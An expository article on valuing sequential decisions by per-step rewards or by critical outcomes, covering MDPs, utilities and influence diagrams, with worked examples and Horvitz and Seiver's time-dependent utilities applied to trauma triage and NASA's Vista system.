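# Valuing critical outcomes or individual steps in sequential decision problems

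## States, rewards, utilities and influence diagrams

In a sequential decision problem, a person or machine makes several choices in a row, with uncertain effects, and each choice changes which options remain later. Examples include a doctor ordering a test and then picking a treatment, or a robot finding its way across a building. According to Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a model of the problem must contain the actions available at each stage, the information at hand for each choice, the effects of the actions, and how desirable those effects are.

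An analyst can express how desirable a course of events is in two main ways. One is to assign a number to every step and add the numbers up. For example, a robot in a maze might lose one point for each step it spends inside, so that the quickest escape scores best. The other is to assign numbers only to a few important outcomes, such as winning, drawing or losing a chess game. Most work on Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of sequential decision problems, values individual steps. *Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 1997) proposed valuing important outcomes instead for urgent problems such as trauma care, where it can be hard to decide what reward to assign to an intermediate state.

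### States, actions and rewards

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions and a table of transition probabilities. The entry P(s′|s,a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The 1999 survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, by Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, uses the example of an office robot that fetches mail and coffee. The state records the robot's location, whether mail is waiting and what the robot is carrying. When the robot tries to move to the next room, it might succeed 90% of the time and stay put the other 10%.

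The Markov assumption is that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook on learning from rewards, describes this as a restriction on the state, not on the process. If something in the past affects what happens next, the analyst has to include it in the state.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or sometimes to each combination of state and time remaining. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from start to end. Because actions have uncertain effects, a policy determines only the probability of each trajectory. The planner looks for the policy with the best average score.

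In principle, the analyst could score each trajectory separately. Boutilier and colleagues begin with this general case, then point out that it is cumbersome. With ten states and two actions, a ten-step run from a fixed start can unfold in up to about ten trillion ways, too many for anyone to rate individually.

Rewards make trajectories easier to score. A reward, r(s,a), is the number assigned to a single step, and a trajectory's score is the sum of its rewards, which reinforcement learning researchers call the return. Boutilier and colleagues give their robot 10 points in any state where no mail is waiting and the robot is carrying none. In one six-state trajectory, the mail arrives and the robot picks it up, carries it to the user and hands it over. The first and last states earn 10 points each, for a return of 20. If every action except staying put subtracts a point, the return drops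 to 16.

Many tasks have no last step, so the plain sum of rewards can grow without limit. Poole and Mackworth remark that it may not make sense to value only the end of such a process, because the agent may never get there. The common fix is to multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, the robot's second 10 points arrive five steps after the first and count for only 5.9. The discounted total cannot exceed the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ. Economists can read γ as an interest rate and engineers as the chance that the machine survives another step, which is probably the more natural reading for a robot.

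### Reward and value

A reward covers one step, while the value of a state is the expected total of future rewards from that state under a given way of acting. Sutton and Barto treat rewards as primary and values as predictions of them, but stress that a good decision maker chooses by value. A state with a low reward can have a high value because states with high rewards tend to follow it.

Poole and Mackworth illustrate the gap with a small example. Sam must decide each weekend whether to party or relax. Partying gives a reward of 10 when Sam is healthy and 2 when Sam is sick, while relaxing gives 7 and 0. Partying therefore always has the higher immediate reward, but when Sam is sick, relaxing gives a 50% chance of being healthy next weekend, compared with 10% for partying.

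Suppose Sam is sick and two weekends remain. On the last one Sam will party regardless, for a reward of 10 if healthy and 2 if sick. Partying now is worth 2 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8. Relaxing now is worth 0 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so Sam should relax even though the immediate reward is zero.

The same thing happened at a much larger scale in an early application of MDPs, a study of catalogue mailing for the retailer Sears, Roebuck that Howard (2002) describes in a recollection first published in 1978. The model had about 50 customer states, with a transition every season, and the reward was the profit from a transition minus the cost of the catalogues. The best policy balanced the expected immediate return against the effect of a mailing on the customer's later states. The predicted gain was a few percent of profitability, or several million dollars a year, and the results closely matched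 the prediction when Sears used the policy.

### Utility and the standard gamble

A planner adds up rewards, but the definition of a reward doesn't specify how to choose the numbers. For whole outcomes, the established method is to use utilities, which are numbers assigned so that the better of two gambles is the one with the higher expected utility. The standard gamble is a question used to find an outcome's utility.

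*Standard gamble* (2016), by the health economics consultancy YHEC, describes the usual medical form, in which a person chooses between the certainty of a fixed number of years in some state of health and a risky option that brings either full health for the same period or immediate death. Suppose a patient has chronic leg pain and the period is ten years. Ten years in full health has utility 1 and immediate death has utility 0. The interviewer offers a choice between ten years with the pain, for certain, and a treatment that gives full health with probability p and otherwise kills. The patient accepts the treatment at p = 0.99, refuses it at 0.70 and cannot decide at 0.90, so the utility of ten years with leg pain is 0.90.

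If an operation has a 60% chance of full health, a 35% chance of changing nothing and a 5% chance of death, its expected utility is 0.60 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.915. This is slightly above the 0.90 for the patient's current health, so by the patient's own answers the operation is worth having.

Poole and Mackworth give the standard argument for trusting this arithmetic. If a person's preferences meet certain conditions (they contain no cycles, for instance, and replacing a prize with an equally good one changes nothing), then every outcome is as good as some gamble between the best and the worst. The analyst replaces each outcome with its equivalent gamble and multiplies out the probabilities. This leaves a single probability of getting the best outcome, and a higher probability is better. The endpoints 0 and 1 are arbitrary, because any scale that keeps the order and relative spacing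 of the outcomes leads to the same decisions.

Real people do not always meet the conditions. In Maurice Allais's 1953 paradox, many people prefer a sure million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of 2.5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, yet prefer a 10% chance of 2.5 million to an 11% chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from both options, so no set of utilities fits both answers. People seem to value certainty for its own sake. The standard gamble always compares a certain option with a risky one, so a respondent with this preference will require a higher p, and the resulting utility will be too high.

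### Working backwards

Once the numbers exist, the same procedure finds the best policy for either form. It starts at the end and works back, so people call it backward induction. Take a process that stops at time T and a utility U(s) that depends only on the state in which it stops, an end-state utility. Then

V_T(s) = U(s)

V_t(s) = max_a Σ P(s′|s,a) V_{t+1}(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. At the last decision, the planner works out the expected utility of each action in each state, keeps the best action and writes its expected utility down as the value of that state. Those values then play the part of U one step earlier, and so on back to the start.

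With rewards there is one extra term:

V_t(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) V_{t+1}(s′) ]

and V_T(s) is zero, or a final reward if the last state earns one. In Sam's case, four rounds of this give a result that is hard to guess. A healthy Sam should party with one, two or three weekends left, but with four left relaxing wins, by 30.50 to 30.42.

If every r is zero and V_T(s) is U(s), the second formula becomes the first. So an end-state utility is formally a reward scheme in which every reward before the end is zero. Sutton and Barto's rewards for chess follow this scheme, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. The two approaches differ little mathematically, but they require a person to supply different numbers. With an end-state utility, the person judges only final states, and the value of every earlier state is calculated.

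The two forms can lead to different actions when they measure different things. Suppose a robot must deliver a laboratory sample by one of two roads. The fast road takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.80. The slow road takes three steps and succeeds with probability 0.95. For simplicity, assume all of the slow road's risk falls on the third step. If the robot fails, the sample is lost.

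The end-state utility is 1 for delivered and 0 for lost. On the slow road, the value just before the third step is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. The two earlier steps carry no risk, so the value at the start is also 0.95. The fast road is worth 0.80, so the robot should take the slow road.

Now keep those two numbers as final rewards and add a cost of 0.1 for every step. Just before the third step on the slow road the value is 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. One step earlier it is 0.75, and at the start it is 0.65. The fast road is worth 0.80 − 0.1 = 0.70, so now the robot should hurry. (The position just before the third step also shows reward and value coming apart: its reward is −0.1 and its value is 0.85.)

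Both calculations are correct. The first leaves time out, which is fine if the arrival time does not matter to the laboratory. The second depends heavily on the penalty of 0.1 per step, which needs justification as much as any utility does. It means that saving one step is worth giving up ten percentage points of the chance of delivery. The recommendation changes at a penalty of 0.075, so an analyst who picked 0.05 because it looked small would have sent the robot down the slow road. A person's preferences also may not split into per-step amounts at all, because that requires conditions beyond those for utility.

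### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram is a graph of uncertain quantities, decisions and values. Ovals stand for uncertain quantities and rectangles for decisions. A value node, which Poole and Mackworth draw as a diamond, holds the utility or one additive part of it. "Value" here means what the analyst cares about, not the expected total of a state. An arrow from a node to an oval means that the oval's probabilities depend on that node. An arrow to a rectangle means that the decision maker will have the node's information when choosing, and an arrow to a diamond means that the utility depends on the node.

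In Poole and Mackworth's one-decision example, the decision is whether to take an umbrella. An oval for the weather has an arrow to an oval for the forecast. The forecast has an arrow to the umbrella decision, but the weather does not, because nobody knows the weather before going out. The weather and the decision both have arrows to the diamond, which holds four utilities: 100 for no umbrella on a dry day, 70 for an umbrella in the rain, 20 for an umbrella on a dry day and 0 for no umbrella in the rain.

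The chance of rain is 0.3. Without a forecast, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 70, and taking it has only 35. With a forecast, the best policy is to take the umbrella only when the forecast is "rainy", which has an expected utility of 77. Shachter explains in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* that comparing a diagram with and without such an information arrow gives the value of the information, which is 7 points here.

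A diagram unrolled over time has one column per step. For the sample robot, each column has an oval for the robot's position and a rectangle for its next move. Arrows run from both to the position in the next column. Each position also has an arrow to the move below it, because the robot knows where it is. Shachter also assumes "no forgetting", meaning that everything known at one decision is still known at the next.

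An influence diagram shows an end-state utility as a single diamond at the far right, which holds the 1 and the 0 and has one arrow into it, from the last position. It shows rewards as a diamond in every column. In Shachter's drawing of an MDP, each of these diamonds has arrows into it from the current state, the current action and the next state, and the total is the sum over all the diamonds. Because the total is a sum, a solver can work on small pieces of the problem, which can reduce computation.

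Solving an influence diagram is another form of backward induction. Shachter's algorithm removes nodes one at a time. It averages over the uncertain quantities that the decision maker will not have seen by the last decision, picks the best action there, and repeats this for each earlier decision until only a single value node is left.

A fairly small group of people developed these tools. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern produced the utility theory in the 1940s. Richard Bellman began working on multistage decisions at the RAND Corporation in 1949, according to extracts from Bellman's autobiography selected by Stuart Dreyfus, and Poole and Mackworth credit Bellman with inventing MDPs in 1957. Ronald Howard's 1960 book, which grew out of the Sears study, added a faster way to find the best policy; Howard reports not having known of Bellman's ideas on that method. In *Influence Diagram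 Retrospective* (2005), Howard and Matheson date the invention of influence diagrams to the mid-1970s, as a replacement for decision trees that were awkward to handle.

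## Assessing utility directly over critical outcomes

An influence diagram with a column for every time step can represent almost any course of events, but someone has to supply its numbers. This is hard even for an expert when the diagram describes an emergency that unfolds over minutes, such as internal bleeding. In 1997, Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, and Adam Seiver, who ran the critical care service in Stanford's surgery department, took up this problem. They started from the full diagram and replaced most of it with judgments of how good the outcome is likely to be if a patient with a given condition gets a given treatment after a given delay.

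### The full model over time

If we leave out time, the decision has four parts: a hidden condition H, such as bleeding into the abdomen; evidence E, such as low blood pressure, which depends on the condition; an action A; and a utility that depends on the action and the condition. The probability of each condition given the evidence is p(H|E).

Heckerman and Horvitz show in *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model* (1990) that probabilities alone are not enough to decide which diseases to consider. If a patient has a 1% chance of syphilis, a program that uses only likelihood will probably not mention the disease. A doctor should still consider it, because penicillin has minimal side effects and untreated syphilis has severe consequences.

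In the full model over time, every step has its own copy of the condition, the evidence and the action. The patient's state at one step influences the state at the next, as in an MDP. Influences can also skip steps. A drug may take several minutes to work, so an action can affect states well after it. Evidence can also be old. Data from the Space Shuttle had to be processed and sent to Earth, so the readings that reached engineers on the ground described an earlier state of the engines.

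Every arrow stands for probabilities that someone must supply. A surgeon might have to estimate the chance that a patient with moderate blood loss at minute 12 will be in shock at minute 13, given fluids at minute 10, and repeat this for the other combinations of state, treatment and time. The planner must then search for the best sequence of actions, including decisions to gather more information.

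Rewards would add another set of numbers that are hard to choose. A minute of low blood pressure matters mainly because it raises the chance of death or lasting damage, so the right reward for that minute depends on what happens afterwards.

### One utility for the whole course of events

Horvitz and Seiver propose two changes. The first is to place all the value on a later outcome, as an end-state utility does, but this alone still leaves every transition probability to assess. The second is to drop most of those probabilities. The expert considers the action, the condition and how long the condition has lasted, and judges the result directly. Horvitz and Seiver write this judgment as u(A,H,t), a time-dependent utility.

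For example, u(operate, bleeding, 20) is the utility of operating on a patient who has been bleeding for 20 minutes. It covers the chance that the patient dies during surgery, the chance of kidney damage, the months of recovery and whatever else may follow. The surgeon has to consider all of this, but does not have to write down how blood pressure changes from minute to minute.

The surgeon also needs to know which later moment to judge. In a fixed-horizon model, the moment comes a set number of periods after the emergency begins or someone notices it, such as 24 hours after the injury. In an indicator model, the moment is marked by an event, which Horvitz and Seiver also call a sentry event. An example is the system's return to equilibrium, when the patient has stabilised or a spacecraft has settled into a new trajectory.

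If the assessor values outcomes at a fixed time, such as 24 hours, one patient may be recovering while another is still in danger, so they have to judge some states whose outcome is far from settled. An indicator event avoids this problem, but it can happen after two hours for one patient and three weeks for another. If the delay matters, the assessor must remember to include it in the utility.

In either model, the assessor uses the moment only as a point from which to look ahead. A patient who leaves intensive care with damaged kidneys faces an uncertain future that may include dialysis, a transplant, or many fairly normal years. Horvitz and Seiver call this the "future life lottery". The assessor rates the whole lottery, because the patient's condition on that day matters mostly for what may follow from it.

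The utility assigned to a critical outcome resembles the value of a state in an MDP more than a reward, except that a person supplies it directly. It should be counted at only one point in the process, because adding it at every step would count the same future repeatedly.

Horvitz and Seiver describe a class of problems they call pathological-process problems, in which something has gone wrong and causes more damage the longer it continues. Such a process typically runs through a well-characterised sequence of states, so an expert can use its duration to judge roughly how far it has gone. The outcome depends heavily on an initial burst of corrective action and is fairly insensitive to alternating between observation and action afterwards. For the equilibrium version, the system must also settle down eventually.

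A propellant failure on the Shuttle fits this description. The failure changes the mixture of fuel and oxidiser, which heats the exhaust until it can destroy key engine parts. The engineers have some initial evidence and must act on it quickly. Managing diabetes fits poorly because the doctor adjusts treatment for years in response to new measurements, and no single delay summarises what happened.

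A model can also fall between these cases. For example, if paramedics can give fluids to a bleeding patient on the way to hospital, the analyst can add that action to the simple model without restoring the whole minute-by-minute diagram.

In *Time-Critical Dynamic Decision Making* (1999), Xiang and Poh also sought a smaller model, but they kept the sequence of states and let a program choose how coarsely to represent it. Their example is a cardiac arrest, in which more than five minutes without effective circulation can damage the brain. The detailed diagram has three steps a minute apart. A coarser one omits the middle step, and another omits brain damage, which might be reasonable after a massive heart attack. The program picks the model with the highest expected utility after subtracting the utility lost during the time needed to solve it.

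This approach keeps the explicit account of how the patient changes, which helps when a new treatment affects only one stage. With u(A,H,t), a new treatment requires a new judgment of the whole outcome. But someone still has to build the detailed models from which the program chooses, and the approach mostly saves computation.

### Asking what a delay costs

Before the trauma project, Horvitz and Rutledge described a way to obtain time-dependent utilities in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (1991). Their method is a version of the standard gamble called the acute-challenge lottery. The interviewer asks a person to imagine a sudden medical emergency and offers two options. One is ordinary treatment, t minutes after the emergency began. The other is an imaginary treatment that causes immediate, painless death with probability p and otherwise removes the problem instantly,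 as if the emergency had never happened.

The interviewer looks for the risk of death, p, at which the person is indifferent between taking that risk to avoid the emergency and receiving ordinary treatment at time t, then repeats the question for longer delays. If immediate death has utility 0 and life without the emergency has utility 1, the utility of ordinary treatment at time t is 1 − p. Suppose a person would accept at most a 5% risk of death to avoid an emergency treated at once, and at most a 10% risk to avoid the same emergency treated five minutes later. The utilities are 0.95 and 0.90, so the five-minute delay lowers utility by 0.05.

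Horvitz and Rutledge express such losses in micromorts. A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of immediate, painless death, so a loss of 0.05 is 50,000 micromorts. Over five minutes, that loss averages about 167 micromorts per second, a rate they call the micromort flux. For small risks, an analyst can also convert micromorts to money using the amount a person would pay to avoid one.

It would be tedious to ask a separate question for every possible delay. The interviewer can ask about a few delays and fit a curve, or assess the curve's parameters directly. Horvitz and Rutledge found two forms useful:

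u(A,H,t) = u(A,H,0) − ct

u(A,H,t) = u(A,H,0) e^(−kt)

In the linear form, each minute reduces the utility by the same amount c until it reaches zero. In the exponential form, each minute removes the same fraction of the remaining utility, so the early minutes reduce it the most. A deadline needs a different function, with little or no loss up to some point and a large loss after it. Horvitz and Seiver also allow for uncertain deadlines.

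A declining utility curve may also need a lower limit. In Protos, a program that Horvitz (1990) built for the dissertation *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, each declining utility converged to a value that the analyst could set to the utility of another outcome. For example, the utility of a very late treatment could level off at that of no treatment instead of falling to that of immediate death.

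Few people have a settled opinion on whether a minute's delay is worth 100 micromorts or 1,000. Heckerman and Horvitz, who used a similar "magic pill" question for treatments in internal medicine, report that most people find the utilities difficult to assess directly, especially when the probabilities are small.

It also matters who answers the lottery question, because it is about a person's own life, but the emergency medical expertise for Protos came from Rutledge, one of the paper's two authors. A physician knows much more than a patient about what a ten-minute delay does to the body, but much less about how that patient would feel about living with the damage. The direct method combines both judgments in one number, so a mistake in either is hard to find later.

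### The expected cost of delayed action

With these utilities, an analyst can calculate what is lost by waiting. The expected cost of delayed action (ECDA) is the expected utility of the best action now minus the expected utility of the best action at time t:

ECDA(t) = max_A Σ p(H|E) u(A,H,0) − max_A Σ p(H|E) u(A,H,t)

where each sum runs over the possible conditions. The best action can be different at the two times.

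This example uses invented numbers. A patient arrives after an accident with a 0.3 probability of internal bleeding, and the surgeon can operate or observe. Observing has utility 1 if the patient is not bleeding and 0.30 if the patient is. Operating on a patient who is not bleeding has utility 0.90, perhaps because it delays treatment of the real problem. Operating on a patient who has bled for t minutes has utility 0.95e^(−0.02t).

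At t = 0, the expected utility is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.915 for operating and 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.79 for observing, so the surgeon should clearly operate. After 30 minutes, the utility of operating on a bleeding patient has fallen from 0.95 to 0.521, which reduces the expected utility of operating to 0.786. Observing is now better by a very small margin, and the ECDA is 0.915 − 0.790 = 0.125.

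| Delay | Operate | Observe | ECDA | Probability of bleeding above which operating is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0.915 | 0.790 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 10 minutes | 0.863 | 0.790 | 0.052 | 0.17 |
| 20 minutes | 0.821 | 0.790 | 0.094 | 0.23 |
| 30 minutes | 0.786 | 0.790 | 0.125 | 0.31 |

The recommendation at 30 minutes is to do nothing, even though the emergency has worsened, because an operation now helps a bleeding patient less. Such a patient is still much better off with an operation, at 0.521 compared with 0.30, but the benefit has shrunk from 0.65 to 0.22, while the harm of an unnecessary operation is still 0.10. With a 0.3 chance of bleeding, the expected benefit of operating is 0.066 and the expected harm is 0.070.

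The last column of the table comes from setting the two expected utilities equal. The threshold probability, p\*, is

p\*(t) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.95e^(−0.02t) − 0.30)

The threshold rises from 0.13 to 0.31 because a late operation does less good, so the surgeon needs to be more confident of the diagnosis to justify one. A floor is useful because the curve drops below 0.30 after about 58 minutes, and the formula would then imply that a bleeding patient does better without surgery. That is almost certainly a defect of the curve.

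The example keeps the probability of bleeding at 0.3, although observing a patient normally provides new evidence. Suppose ten minutes of observation would reveal for certain whether the patient was bleeding. The surgeon could then operate only on bleeders, for an expected utility of 0.3 × 0.778 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.933. This is higher than the 0.915 from operating at once, even though the ECDA for ten minutes is positive. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile if a certain answer arrives within about 14 minutes. The simple model therefore depends on further observation adding little, and an analyst should check that this is true before using the ECDA to rule out a test.

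Horvitz and Rutledge studied a related tradeoff in Protos, where the delay came from the computer's calculations. The program calculated upper and lower bounds on the probability of a disease and tightened them as it ran, while the utility of late treatment fell and the threshold moved. In one respiratory case, Protos stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against a dangerous ventilation therapy. When utility fell more slowly, it ran for 40 seconds and gave the same recommendation. In a cardiac case, a sharp fall in the patient's blood pressure raised the decay constant from 0.001 to 0.008, and the computing time dropped from 115 seconds to 30.

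Horvitz and Rutledge found that small changes in the utility curves sometimes changed the action Protos recommended, which is worrying when the curves come from questions that people struggle to answer. An analyst can test for this by varying the curve. If the bleeding example used a linear loss with the same initial slope, the recommendation would switch after about 22 minutes instead of 29.

Hospital records provide another check, though not a straightforward one. Clarke, Trooskin and colleagues (2002), in *Time to laparotomy for intra-abdominal bleeding from trauma does affect survival*, studied 243 patients in Pennsylvania with low blood pressure and major abdominal injuries, of whom 98 died. Among the 165 who spent no more than 90 minutes in the emergency department, the probability of death rose by about one percentage point for every three minutes there. Survival fell much more slowly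 than in the invented example. If each point of survival counts as a point of utility, operating at 30 minutes has a utility of 0.884, which is still better than observing for the full 90 minutes.

Beyond 90 minutes, however, Clarke and colleagues found a lower risk than at any earlier time. This is probably because surgeons operated first on the patients in the worst condition, and those who could wait had less serious bleeding, rather than because waiting helped them.

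The same pattern appears in *Emergency surgery for blunt abdominal trauma in polytrauma* (Rausch, Kalbas and colleagues, 2026), a study of 190 severely injured patients in Zurich. Of those who had surgery within an hour of arrival, 51.6% died, compared with 26.3% of those who had it one to three hours after arrival. The early group had lower blood pressure and more severe injuries. After adjusting for such differences, Rausch and colleagues found no independent association between the timing of surgery within the first three hours and death, although a study of this size could easily miss a modest effect. An analyst who based a utility curve on the raw figures would conclude that delay saves lives. Experts can correct for this kind of selection, but they learned from similar patients and may have absorbed some of the same bias.

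### Uncertain delays and later mistakes

The basic ECDA assumes a known start time for the process, but a patient at an accident scene may have been bleeding for an unknown time before anyone arrives. Horvitz and Seiver therefore average the loss in expected utility from further delay over the possible durations. If the patient in the example has been bleeding for either 0 or 20 minutes, with equal probability, a further ten minutes lowers expected utility by 0.052 in one case and 0.031 in the other, or 0.041 on average.

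Their formula uses the best later action for each duration, which assumes the surgeon will find out how long the bleeding has lasted. If the surgeon never finds out and has to choose one action for both durations, the loss rises slightly to 0.043.

The harm from waiting also depends on what care the patient receives in the meantime, such as whether they spend 20 minutes unattended or receiving fluids. Horvitz and Seiver call this background treatment, or the lack of it, the default state of control, and they include it in the full definition of the utility. A curve assessed for untreated patients will overstate the harm from delay for patients whom a paramedic is already helping.

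Ambulance crews must decide whether to stabilise a patient on the spot or "load and go". Horvitz and Seiver convert the benefit of local treatment into time. Suppose the journey to hospital takes 20 minutes, and treatment at the scene takes another 8 minutes but slows the damage by the equivalent of 12. The effective delay is 20 + 8 − 12 = 16 minutes. In the bleeding example, this reduces the ECDA from 0.094 to 0.078, so the crew should stay and treat. If the treatment offset only 5 minutes of delay, they should leave at once. The equivalent time has to be assessed separately for each condition, since fluids that help with abdominal bleeding may do nothing for an injured brain.

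The ECDA assumes that whoever acts later will choose the best action, but a tired team may not. Another variant, the expected cost of delay and misdiagnosis (ECDM), replaces the best later action with an average over the actions people are likely to take. In the bleeding example, the best action after ten minutes is to operate, which has an expected utility of 0.863. If there is a 40% chance that the team will observe instead, the average is 0.6 × 0.863 + 0.4 × 0.790 = 0.834, so the ECDM is 0.081, compared with an ECDA of 0.052.

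By Horvitz and Seiver's formulas, the ECDA is a lower bound on the cost of delay, though they describe it as an upper bound. An average over possible actions can never be better than the best of them, so allowing for later mistakes can only increase the cost.

Some applications need much less detail. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999), used the idea to decide when a computer should interrupt someone about a new email. They sorted messages into classes of urgency and gave each class a constant rate of loss, rather than listing the actions each message called for and assessing their utilities at different delays. The expected loss from leaving a message unread is then the delay multiplied by the average of these rates, weighted by the probability of each class.

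One of the three authors rated 200 messages for urgency on a scale from 1 to 100, and the ratings correlated at 0.9 with the program's estimates. This is good evidence that the program could reproduce one person's sense of urgency, but weaker evidence about the actual costs of delay, which nobody measured.

### Triage at a trauma scene

The trauma project applied the method to a problem with much higher stakes. Skilled trauma surgeons are rarely present at an accident, so paramedics must decide which patients to move first. Horvitz and Seiver worked with surgeons to build a probabilistic model that calculates the probability of each of several major physiological problems from signs a paramedic can recognise. The surgeons then estimated how the chance of long-term survival for each problem depends on the delay before the patient reaches a trauma centre.

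These curves are survival probabilities and do not come from an acute-challenge lottery. They can serve as utilities if death counts as 0 and every survival counts as 1. Patients are then easy to compare because they are all on the same scale. With the lottery, a utility of 1 instead means the life a particular person had before the emergency, which may be very different for a healthy teenager and an elderly person with heart disease. However, counting every survival as 1 treats a survivor with severe brain damage the same as one who recovers completely.

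Horvitz and Seiver illustrate the model with an unconscious motorcyclist. The most likely diagnosis is a severe, permanent brain injury, for which prompt treatment typically makes little difference. But there is a 0.1 probability of an intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull), in which case the patient would benefit from immediate transport. If a delay reduced the chance of surviving a haemorrhage by, say, 40 percentage points and had no effect on the permanent injury, the ECDA would be 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, all of it from the less likely diagnosis.

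A dispatcher with several casualties and one ambulance could compare the expected losses under different transport plans. The patient with the lowest chance of survival would not necessarily go first, because someone who will probably die regardless of treatment loses little by waiting, while a patient in better condition may lose a great deal. Travel times are uncertain, so the calculation averages over the possible times given the route and the time of day.

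The model also assumes that each patient has exactly one primary problem. This keeps the number of curves small, but Horvitz and Seiver acknowledge that it ignores how several problems at once may be more urgent, and having several problems must be common after a serious road accident. Heckerman and Horvitz's earlier model of internal medicine partly addresses this by adding value nodes for harmful interactions between particular diseases and treatments, but each added node needs its own assessments.

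The trauma system was experimental. The motorcyclist example shows that the model can produce a sensible ranking from realistic evidence, but Horvitz and Seiver do not report a trial comparing it with paramedics' own decisions or any effect on survival.

### Vista at Mission Control

The same ideas went into regular use in Vista, a system for engineers at NASA's Mission Control Center in Houston who monitored the Space Shuttle's propulsion. The Shuttle had two large orbital manoeuvring engines, which it fired for major changes of orbit. If something seemed wrong during a firing, the engineers had to decide quickly whether to continue, stop or switch to a backup arrangement. Horvitz and Barry, in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (1995), explain that continuing could destroy an engine or the whole Shuttle, while stopping too early could force the crew to ditch in the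 ocean or miss an opportunity to re-enter the atmosphere.

Giving each second of a firing a sensible reward would be difficult, because what matters is the Shuttle's speed when the firing ends and the condition of the engines it may need later. Horvitz and Barry therefore describe assessing utility through the chance of ending the mission early or, in the worst cases, losing the Shuttle. This chance depended on the fault, the action and how long the fault had lasted. An expert also estimated how the probability of damaging or destroying an engine would rise if a firing continued during a propellant failure.

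Vista's early prototype used time in a simpler way. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions*, Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues (1992) describe a screen with two lists of possible faults. One list ranked the faults by probability. The other ranked them by probability multiplied by the relative harm of delay, which a flight controller had supplied, so an unlikely but urgent fault could move up the list.

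The next version, Vista-II, entered service in 1993. It interpreted live data from the Shuttle and ranked the possible faults and the available actions. *Vista Goes Online*, which Barry, Horvitz and colleagues wrote while the system was undergoing certification, describes Vista-II's utility model in detail. The four actions were to continue the firing, stop it, or switch to either of two backup configurations. Each combination of action and fault had a weight. The program calculated an action's expected utility by multiplying each of its weights by the probability of the corresponding fault and adding the results.

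The weights came from surveys of the flight controllers responsible for these firings, and reflected what experienced controllers felt was the right response (Barry and colleagues use the phrase "gut feeling"). The user could select different weights depending on whether the firing was critical, whether it had to reach a minimum target and what the backup systems could still do. Barry and colleagues describe no explicit term for elapsed time, so the version they describe seems to have been closer to a table of u(A,H) for different situations than to the full u(A,H,t).

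Vista-II shows that experts could provide utilities for whole outcomes and that a program could use them with live data in a demanding workplace. Barry and colleagues report that the model worked extremely well in rigorous tests, and Horvitz and Barry found that experts and trainees were enthusiastic. Neither paper gives figures for how often the advice was right or compares engineers' decisions with and without the system.

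The evidence about effort has a similar gap. Horvitz and Seiver say, from their experience with Vista, that assessing time-dependent utilities directly "can ease the burden" of modelling changing probabilities. This is plausible, and they had built the models themselves. But none of the papers on Protos, Vista or the trauma system reports a measured comparison, such as the hours experts needed to build a direct model and a step-by-step model of the same problem. An analyst can count the judgments each kind of model requires, but one question about the outcome of a 20-minute haemorrhage may take longer to answer, and produce a less reliable answer, than several questions about what happens in the next minute.

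## How much judgment and computation each form requires

### Counting the numbers

An MDP for a hospital with 20 patient states and 4 treatments needs a reward for each combination of state and treatment, or 80 in all. It also needs the probability that each combination leads to each of the 20 states at the next step. For each combination, these 20 probabilities add up to 1, so the expert has to supply only 19, or 80 × 19 = 1,520 in all.

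With an end-state utility, the hospital might sort final outcomes into five classes, from full recovery to death. The best class has utility 1 and the worst has 0, so three standard gambles are enough to find the utilities of the other three. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 1995) shows that, in general, N outcomes need N − 2 utilities, and a probability distribution over them needs N − 1 probabilities.

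Using three judgments instead of 80 reduces the total number of inputs by less than 5%, from 1,600 to 1,523, because the planner still needs all 1,520 transition probabilities. To reduce the total much further, the analyst has to drop the transition probabilities too, as Horvitz and Seiver's u(A,H,t) does. With 4 treatments, 5 possible conditions and a two-parameter curve for each pair, the expert supplies 40 numbers, and the probabilities of the five conditions add four more.

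This comparison overstates the direct method's advantage, because few experts would fill in the whole transition table. If each treatment can lead to only three next states, 160 free probabilities are enough. Rewards often follow a simple rule too, such as the sample robot's penalty of 0.1 for every step.

The direct model also needs more numbers as more circumstances affect the outcome. Horvitz and Seiver point out that a severe haemorrhage would progress differently in a patient with a history of heart disease, so such patients need their own curves. If the hospital distinguishes two medical histories and two levels of care on the way to hospital, the 40 numbers become 160, and the direct method loses most of its advantage over a sparse step-by-step model.

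### What one judgment contains

An expert who assesses u(A,H,t) has to estimate what a planner would otherwise calculate. If τ is a possible trajectory after the treatment, U(τ) is its utility and π is the policy that doctors will follow later, then a consistent expert's answer is

u(A,H,t) = Σ P(τ|A,H,t,π) U(τ)

where the sum runs over all the trajectories. The expert gives only the left-hand side. The saving comes from never writing down the right-hand side, which contains both the later course of the illness and the later decisions.

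Suppose that 50% of patients who leave intensive care with damaged kidneys recover, 30% stay on dialysis and 20% receive a transplant. If these outcomes have utilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.85, such a patient's expected utility is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.825. An expert using the direct method might give the figure of 0.825 without doing this calculation.

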